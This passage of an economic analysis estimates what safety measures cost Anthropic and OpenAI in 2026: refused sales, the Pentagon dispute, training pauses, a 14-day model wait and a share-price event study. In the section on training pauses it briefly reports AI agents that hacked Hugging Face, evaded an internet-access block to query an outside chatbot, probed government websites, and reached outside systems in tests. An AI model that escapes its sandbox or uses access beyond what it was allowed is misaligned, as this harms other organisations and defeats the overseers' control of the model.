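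The product and its terms also changed. Subscribers had Fable 5 at no extra cost before the suspension, so Anthropic would have lost little subscription revenue at first, even if subscribers missed the model badly. When it came back, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly usage limits on it for a week and then had to buy credits. The returning model also had a stricter filter, which flagged more harmless coding requests.

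Anthropic could learn more from its own records. Fable 5 returned on 1 July for customers who bought directly from Anthropic, and later for those who bought through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The company could compare how the two groups' daily spending changed, after checking that spending in both groups had followed similar trends before 9 June. Some customers buy through both channels and could have moved their work to Anthropic while they waited, which would make the loss from waiting look larger than it was.

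Even a precise result from the suspension would apply poorly to Mythos Preview. Steptoe, a law firm, warned that teams relying on one model had seen that it could disappear without notice. Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that foreign customers would drift away. A customer that loses a tool it has started to use may look for a second supplier so it can continue its work, but a customer that never had the tool has no such work to continue. An estimate based on the suspension would therefore probably overstate how many customers a planned restriction drives away. The suspension also resulted from a government order, not from a safety measure that Anthropic chose.

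### Refusing Chinese-controlled companies

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from China or other places where it doesn't offer its products. It already barred use in those places, but Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says some companies were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. The Decoder reports that the rule also covers customers who buy through cloud services, and that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected.

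The revenue figure is less well supported than the rule. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an executive told the Financial Times the effect would be in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) repeats the figure from the same interview, so the two reports aren't independent. Neither names the executive, and the quotation doesn't give a period or separate existing sales from future ones.

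Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that third-quarter revenue in 2026 was up 1,127 percent on a year earlier. That implies revenue of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, an annual rate of $5.5 billion. If the figure for refused sales means $100 million to $300 million a year, those sales were worth 2 to 5 percent of revenue at that rate, a noticeable but modest share.

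If the excluded companies had increased their spending as fast as Anthropic's other customers, they would have been paying $1.2 billion to $3.7 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. I wouldn't use that range as an estimate of the loss, because large Chinese technology companies build their own models and might have switched to them anyway, and a company still short of chips could sell much of the freed capacity to someone else. If replacement customers brought in 90 percent as much revenue from the same chips, refusing $250 million of sales would cost about $25 million.

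Refusing a customer can protect later sales. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to do this with Claude, and Asianet Newsable notes that the amended prospectus doesn't show how much revenue distillation brings in. If a customer would pay $10 million for answers and use them to build a rival that takes $30 million of contribution margin from Anthropic, the company is better off refusing, but an estimate that counts only the $10 million would show a loss.

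The executive had reasons to overstate or understate the figure, since a larger one makes a company look more principled and a smaller one reassures investors. The Decoder reports that the executive also expected competitors to gain some of the business. That is plausible, but it isn't evidence for the dollar amount, which only customer records could confirm.

### The dispute with the Department of Defense

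The 2026 dispute began over the assurances Anthropic wanted about how the military would use its AI, but it soon involved customers who had nothing to do with those uses. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Department of Defense designated the company a supply-chain risk. Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, said that defence contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, but the formal designation covered only work on defence contracts, according to Anthropic's account in Fortune (2026).

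Anthropic sued on 9 March. In court filings quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone were at risk. Across the whole business, he estimated that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A commentary in Fortune (2026) put the department's contract at $200 million and described it as much less important than the effect on other customers.

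| Kind of loss | Figure | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Military uses that Anthropic refused | None published | Observers may wrongly treat the whole contract as the price of refusing |
| Contract that the department ended | $200 million | Overstates the yearly loss if payments were to run for several years |
| All Defense Department work at risk | Hundreds of millions in 2026 | Anthropic was asking a court for urgent help |
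| Customers across the whole business | Multiple billions in 2026 | The same, and it depends on guesses about customers' reactions |

These amounts overlap, so adding them would count some revenue twice. The department's work at risk presumably includes its own contract, and the estimate for the whole business includes both.

Government contracts brought in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to a draft prospectus described in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. That is less than $46 million if the share refers to 2025, when revenue was $4.6 billion, or less than about $350 million if it refers to the twelve months to September 2026. Rao's "hundreds of millions" can still be right, because he was forecasting a year of rapid growth and may have included contractors that use Claude for defence work.

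His larger estimate accounts for how likely each customer was to take what he called a "maximal reading" of the government's actions. Suppose a group of customers who together spend $10 billion a year each have a 10 percent chance of leaving. The expected loss is $1 billion. But these customers watch the same news and may react together, so the company could lose almost nothing or most of the $10 billion. If it reports only the expected loss, it leaves out the risk of a much larger one, which matters most to its lenders.

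A lawsuit gives a company reason to forecast heavy losses. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reports that, at a hearing the day after it sued, Anthropic told the judge it could lose billions and urged her to act quickly. A court is more likely to step in early if waiting would do lasting damage, and Rao said the harm would be "almost impossible to reverse". His statements about existing contracts are fairly trustworthy because he could face penalties for lying to a court, but that threat does much less to deter a pessimistic forecast.

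The prospectus has a different bias. US securities law gives a company good reason to warn investors about anything that might go wrong, but also to avoid giving them an alarming figure it can't support. Anthropic warned that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the February events. This warning is consistent with Rao's forecast but doesn't confirm it, even though Anthropic had seven more months of sales records by then.

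Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so its business didn't collapse, but that figure doesn't measure how much more it would have earned without the dispute. On 27 August a federal court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The ruling should reassure undecided customers, but it doesn't restore lost sales or bring back customers who had moved to another supplier.

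Although the government's response was unlawful, the losses still count as a cost of Anthropic's limits if accepting the department's terms would have prevented the designation. An estimate made in February should weight the losses by their likelihood at the time, and one made in December should use what happened. Both should subtract from the lost margin what Anthropic earned by serving other customers with the same chips, and the margin on any contracts it won because customers admired its position.

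## The 2026 training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

A developer that withholds a finished model, or restricts who may buy it, gives up sales it could make now. A training pause doesn't reduce current sales, because customers can't yet buy the model being trained. The developer loses sales only months later, if that model is released late, and its profit may even rise in the meantime.

### What each company stopped

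OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, according to a list of incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 7 August, OpenAI gave a second reason for caution, saying in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra. The table lists the main pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic.

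| When in 2026 | Developer | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July intrusion | OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Until each run met new security rules |
| By 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier RL run | No end date given in advance |
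| Late September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Until it had further safeguards |
| November | Anthropic | The start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January |
| From 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better |

The first three rows follow OpenAI's post of 18 August, except for the restart date, which the company gave in September. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré, 2026) called the whole episode an indefinite halt, but only the hold on the largest run was open-ended. The two-week pause and the hold also overlapped, so adding their lengths would overstate the time lost. Dupré does quote OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, as saying that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

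News agencies gave different causes for the September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around a block on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

In its prospectus of 26 October, as quoted by Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights (its learned parameters) from theft. On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, for both security and alignment. These are almost certainly the same delay, so adding them to get more than ten weeks would count it twice. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported that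 Anthropic had paused training, but the company had postponed a run that it hadn't started.

The length of the delay is still vague. Moving the start from November to January could delay it by 32 to 91 days, depending on the exact dates. "At least six weeks" raises the minimum to 42 days but sets no maximum, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

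### Where the cost falls

The cost of a pause depends on how the developer uses the chips it frees. In August, OpenAI reassigned most of the chips freed from its Astra-class models to other models, so little of the hardware stood idle. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first, so capability research waited longest.

Anthropic's delay probably freed many chips at a time when customers wanted more than it could supply. The company could use the chips to serve customers or let some of its expensive short-term contracts lapse.

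A hypothetical developer plans a 12-week training run that uses $50 million of compute a week. The run was due to start six weeks before the end of the year, but the developer postpones it to 1 January. Each dollar of freed compute earns $1.20 from customers after partners' fees. Once on sale, the new model would add $100 million a week to what older models earn. The next model is still released on its original date.

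| Effect of the delay | Change in profit |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter: chips serve customers for six extra weeks | +$360 million |
| First quarter: training keeps chips from customers for six extra weeks | −$360 million |
| Later: the new model goes on sale six weeks late | −$600 million |
| Total | −$600 million |

The developer reports $360 million more profit for the quarter in which it delayed training. Its accounts would show lower research spending and higher revenue, and an investor might credit the managers with better cost control. The compute bill stays the same throughout. If the chips had sat idle in the fourth quarter, but customers were waiting for them in the first, the delay would cost $960 million. Anthropic's results for the last quarter of 2026 may improve in a similar way, so a good quarter would not be evidence that the delay cost nothing.

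A pause in RL usually affects sales sooner, since RL comes closer to release. But a two-week pause delays a release by two weeks only if nothing else is holding it up. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If the model's security checks would have lasted until then anyway, OpenAI lost no sales of it because of the two-week RL pause, though the model may have been slightly worse. The largest RL run resumed only six days before the launch, so OpenAI probably intended that run for a later model.

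OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving an amount. Some of that work may pay for itself. During the hold, the company did smaller training runs to see how its models behaved. If a $200 million run has a 15 percent chance of a fault that would force a restart, and smaller runs catch the fault beforehand, the developer saves an expected $30 million.

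### The reassigned staff

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, monitoring and related teams, and that more than 100 further employees were changing jobs on 30 November. A hundred people are about 2 percent of Anthropic's staff at the end of September. The accounting cost of moving them is close to zero because their pay doesn't change, although the safety teams' budgets grow by the amount of that pay.

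If each employee would otherwise have added $2 million a year to profit, the opportunity cost of moving 100 of them is $23 million for six weeks and $200 million for a year. The actual figure depends heavily on which employees Anthropic moved. Managers normally give up their least valuable projects first, but protecting model weights requires strong infrastructure engineers, who are also needed for large training runs.

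Some of the 100 reassigned employees would presumably have worked on the postponed run, so adding the full value of their work to the profit lost to the delay would count part of the loss twice. Scripps News says Anthropic is using the six-week delay to move technical employees to safety and security, so the delay and the reassignment are nearly a single safety measure.

Their work also has commercial uses. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and was replacing software from outside suppliers with its own. A company with secrets worth a trillion dollars would have fixed many of those problems even if it cared only about profit.

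### Whether a delay compounds

Developers use each model to help build the next, so delaying a model can slow research as well as sales. Anthropic's prospectus described the gains from this process as compounding and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". If the gains do compound, the effect of losing six weeks now could be much larger in two years.

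"Compounding" here means that the gap in ability can grow even while the delay in weeks stays the same. Suppose a developer's models gain 10 points a year on some index, and AI assistance doubles that pace every year. If the developer starts everything six weeks late, it will still be six weeks late two years afterwards. But its gap to a rival that kept to schedule would grow from about 1.1 points today to 2.2 points in a year and 4.4 points in two years. At a steady pace, the gap would stay at 1.2 points.

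The delay itself can shrink because new chips arrive on their contracted dates whether or not a run has started. Growing compute shortened the delays in Gan's model for the same reason. Researchers also keep improving their methods during a pause, so a run that starts in January can use ideas that weren't ready in November. UA.News reports that Amodei said smaller-scale research was continuing and would recover some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

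In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace, which gave little support for strong compounding. A newer and higher outside estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which examined internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

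The two findings conflict less than they seem to. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's estimate was at least 1.5 in September and then about 1.7, and the figure reached 1.9 once METR included unreleased models. A company whose pace has risen by half can truthfully say that its pace hasn't doubled. METR's interval also includes many values below two.

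Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes serious weaknesses in METR's estimate. METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 after allowing for more than statistical error. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

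There is now fairly good evidence that the pace has increased, but weaker evidence that the gains compound, because a single lasting rise to 1.9 times the earlier pace would fit the same average. METR found that AI's contribution was growing. It also saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. A cautious estimate would count six weeks at Anthropic as 9 to 17 weeks of progress at the earlier pace, less whatever the smaller-scale research recovers, with no further multiplier for later years.

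### The 14-day wait

After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on making future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment research are exempt. Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so the cost is the extra progress they would have made with the new one.

METR learned of three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training in July, in August–September and in September–October, or roughly one every six weeks. If each model made capability research 10 percent faster than the last, the pace would more than double in a year. With a 14-day wait for each new model, researchers would spend a third of their time using the older one, working at 91 percent of the speed the new one would allow, and would lose about 3 percent of their progress.

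Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. On the same assumptions, researchers would always be at least one model behind. They would lose about 13 percent of their progress with a 60-day wait and about 18 percent with a 90-day wait. A developer that trains new models less often would lose less.

METR's figures also suggest an upper limit on the progress lost under Anthropic's own rule. METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, so without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one instead of 1.9. Giving up all AI assistance for 14 days would therefore mean losing about five days of progress at October's pace, and the rule takes away only the newest model. In informal polls, employees rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the latest model, which would raise the loss from 14 days without AI to nearly 13 days of progress. METR regarded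 those answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed doesn't carry over to a whole company.

The rule's cost also depends on the baseline. If Anthropic would spend five days testing a new model before letting researchers use it even without the rule, the rule adds only nine days. It may add even less in practice, because Anthropic decides which projects count as safety work. Tech Trenches considers the boundary between safety work and other work the rule's main weakness. To measure the cost, an analyst would therefore have to know how many projects actually stopped.

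### What would have happened anyway

OpenAI may not have been able to carry on as before after its models broke into another company. Customers, suppliers and investigators would have wanted to know how the agents got out, and OpenAI's engineers needed to find out before they could safely run more of them. Any part of the pause that every developer would have needed in that position is a cost of the incident, and only the rest is a cost of OpenAI's caution.

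Suppose a developer would have earned $1 billion over six months without the intrusion. After the intrusion, it would earn $800 million if it did only the minimum needed to satisfy customers and investigators. It chooses a longer pause and earns $740 million. The incident cost it $200 million, and the extra caution cost $60 million. If the developer said it had sacrificed $260 million for safety, it would overstate the cost of its decision more than fourfold.

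If ignoring the problem brought in $900 million but carried a 30 percent chance of a second intrusion costing $500 million, the expected profit would be $750 million. That is less than the minimum response would earn, so the minimum response is still the best alternative and the longer pause costs $60 million.

The baseline for OpenAI's August pause is hard to set because OpenAI's post gave two reasons for the pause, the intrusion and Astra's hacking ability. But OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Fortune adds that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, had committed it to pausing development if a model reached the critical level.

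If either reason alone would have led to the same two-week pause, removing one would have saved nothing, so dividing the cost between them would be arbitrary. But the cost of the earlier stop belongs to the incident, because OpenAI halted code execution immediately after the intrusion, before it had concluded anything about Astra.

When OpenAI adopted the policy, the policy's cost included the profit the company expected to lose in any future pause, multiplied by the probability of a pause. By August 2026, OpenAI could continue training only by breaking a published promise and accepting any lawsuits, resignations or lost contracts that followed. The avoidable cost of keeping the promise was therefore lower than the value of the lost research.

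More of Anthropic's delay looks like a free choice. Amodei said that no incident had caused it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. But Hindustan Times reports that four of Anthropic's models had reached outside computer systems during tests, and that the company then suspended some cyber tests and higher-risk RL environments. Those suspensions should be counted as responses to the incidents rather than as free choices.

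Outsiders also can't be sure that the pretraining delay was entirely voluntary. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead", and replies that circumstances sometimes force the company's decisions in ways that aren't obvious. If the new secure computing clusters would not have been ready before mid-December anyway, and no sensible company would train a valuable model without them, safety added only the weeks of delay after that. Theft of the weights would also have been a commercial disaster. If the next model were worth $10 billion in profit, and the extra security reduced the chance of losing half of that by 2 percentage points, the security would be worth $100 million to shareholders alone.

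### When rivals pause too

A developer that pauses alone gives its rivals time to take its customers. If the rivals also pause, customers have no better product to switch to, and the developer's only loss comes from earning some profit later than planned. The table shows hypothetical changes in one developer's profit, compared with a world in which neither it nor its rival pauses.

| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
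|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | −$200 million | −$600 million |
| Developer carries on | +$300 million | 0 |

If an agreement or a law means that either both developers pause or neither does, pausing costs a developer $200 million. If there is no agreement or law and the rival won't pause, it costs $600 million. The extra $400 million is the profit the developer loses when customers move to the rival.

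The saving is much smaller if the rival has already paused and will stay paused whatever the developer does. Carrying on would then bring in an extra $300 million, so pausing would cost $500 million. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) had the opportunity to carry on while rivals pause in mind when he said that Anthropic would most likely be the first to reach AGI (AI that can do most human work) if it alone didn't pause.

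The real pauses weren't coordinated in this way. In August OpenAI paused some training, and Anthropic did not follow. In the autumn Anthropic postponed pretraining. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and OpenAI launched two models on 17 November. Axios reports that the leading companies had jointly signed a letter on "pacing the frontier", but the letter didn't commit any of them to stopping on a given date.

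A law could coordinate decisions that the companies otherwise make separately. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a given level of capability are developed within a jurisdiction. A US pacing law would bind every developer in the country but leave Chinese developers free to continue. If US developers lead them by six to twelve months, a six-week delay uses up between 12 and 23 percent of that lead.

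Such a law could also benefit the companies that ask for it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objected that rules only large laboratories can afford to follow would let them keep out new competitors. If he is right, Anthropic's shareholders would gain from the reduced competition, and that gain would have to be subtracted from the cost of the company's own pauses. His argument applies less to a waiting period for frontier models, because few start-ups train them.

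### Measuring the delay by Anthropic's share price

Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks when Amodei announced the delay, so investors could put a price on it almost at once. Economists often estimate the cost of such news with an event study, which compares a share's movement with that of the market:

**Estimated effect = (change in the share price − change in the market) × value of the company**

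Anthropic's shares closed at $91.88 on Friday 27 November and at $106.45 on Monday 30 November, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a rise of 15.9 percent. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45 percent and the S&P 500 rose 0.65 percent, according to Expansión's *Wall Street rebota con Anthropic y Nvidia, pero cierra noviembre en rojo* (2026). Scripps News puts Anthropic's value at about $1.3 trillion, so each percentage point is worth about $13 billion.

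The next table repeats the calculation with different benchmarks. The figures for chip and AI companies come from Newsit's *Wall Street* (2026).

| Benchmark | Its rise | Anthropic's extra rise | Estimated effect on value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.65% | 15.2 points | +$198 billion |
| Nasdaq Composite | 1.45% | 14.4 points | +$187 billion |
| Philadelphia chip index | 2.7% | 13.2 points | +$171 billion |
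| Alphabet, Google's parent company | 7% | 8.9 points | +$115 billion |
| CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips | 9% | 6.9 points | +$89 billion |

Taken literally, the Nasdaq comparison means that starting a training run six weeks late made Anthropic $187 billion more valuable. That is more than five times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. No plausible gain in reputation or security could be so large, so something else must have moved the price.

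The choice of company value makes less difference. Using a starting value of about $1.2 trillion, calculated from the share prices and the $190 billion rise reported that day, would lower every estimate by about 8 percent. Using the $1.6 trillion figure in The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), which includes shares that employees and investors may still receive, would raise every estimate by about 30 percent.

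The main problem is that AI shares were recovering from a sell-off. Anthropic had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November, well below its $83 offer price, and had rebounded 24 percent from that low before the announcement. A share that falls further than the market in a slump will often rise further in a recovery, so subtracting the Nasdaq's 1.45 percent removes too little of the recovery. Using Alphabet and CoreWeave, which are closer comparisons, roughly halves the estimate. But Alphabet is also a rival, so if the delay helped Google, Alphabet's shares would rise for that reason, and subtracting that rise would overstate the cost of Anthropic's delay.

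Economists normally use several months of prices to estimate how strongly a share reacts to the market. Anthropic had only six trading days before the announcement, and they were volatile. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Sinks 10% On First Full-Day Of Trading Post Nasdaq Debut* reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on the first day, closed at $97.17 and fell by more than 10 percent the next morning, amid general worries about AI. If daily moves of 8 percent in either direction were typical, an event study couldn't reliably detect a cost below about $200 billion. The $600 million cost of the delay in the earlier example is less than 0.05 percent of Anthropic's value.

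Looking at a shorter period helps a little. The Financial Times' *Anthropic delays next model launch to improve safety* (2026) appeared at 09:09 New York time, before trading began. Anthropic opened at $96.71, up 5.3 percent, which added about $68 billion to its market value. Two-thirds of the day's rise came after traders had seen the headline, so that part probably had other causes. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* lists three: reports of a coming announcement about encryption, speculation that November revenue had beaten expectations, and the share's entry into the MSCI indexes at that day's close, which required some funds to buy it.

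The price change also reflects investors' reactions to more than the delay. The same essay announced the 14-day wait and the hold on new releases, and called for legislation that would slow Anthropic's competitors as well. Some shareholders may have welcomed a law that made caution cheaper for Anthropic, while others may have feared slower growth across the industry. Amodei also wrote that AI may soon be able to build its own successors, which a trader could take as a sign that Anthropic's unreleased models were very good.

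Most importantly, Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, before its shares began trading, so investors who bought at $83 on 19 November could have allowed for it. At most, the news on 30 November was that "more than a month" had become "at least six weeks", a difference of less than two weeks. Share prices react to new information, so the price would barely move when a company repeats a decision investors already know about, even an expensive one.

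If Anthropic extends the delay in January, the announcement will be a better test. Its shares will have traded for several weeks by then, so analysts could compare prices in the minutes before and after the news, if the company announces nothing else at the same time. They still couldn't detect a cost of $1 billion, which is less than 0.1 percent of the company's value, but they could check whether investors expect six more weeks to cost $50 billion or $100 billion.
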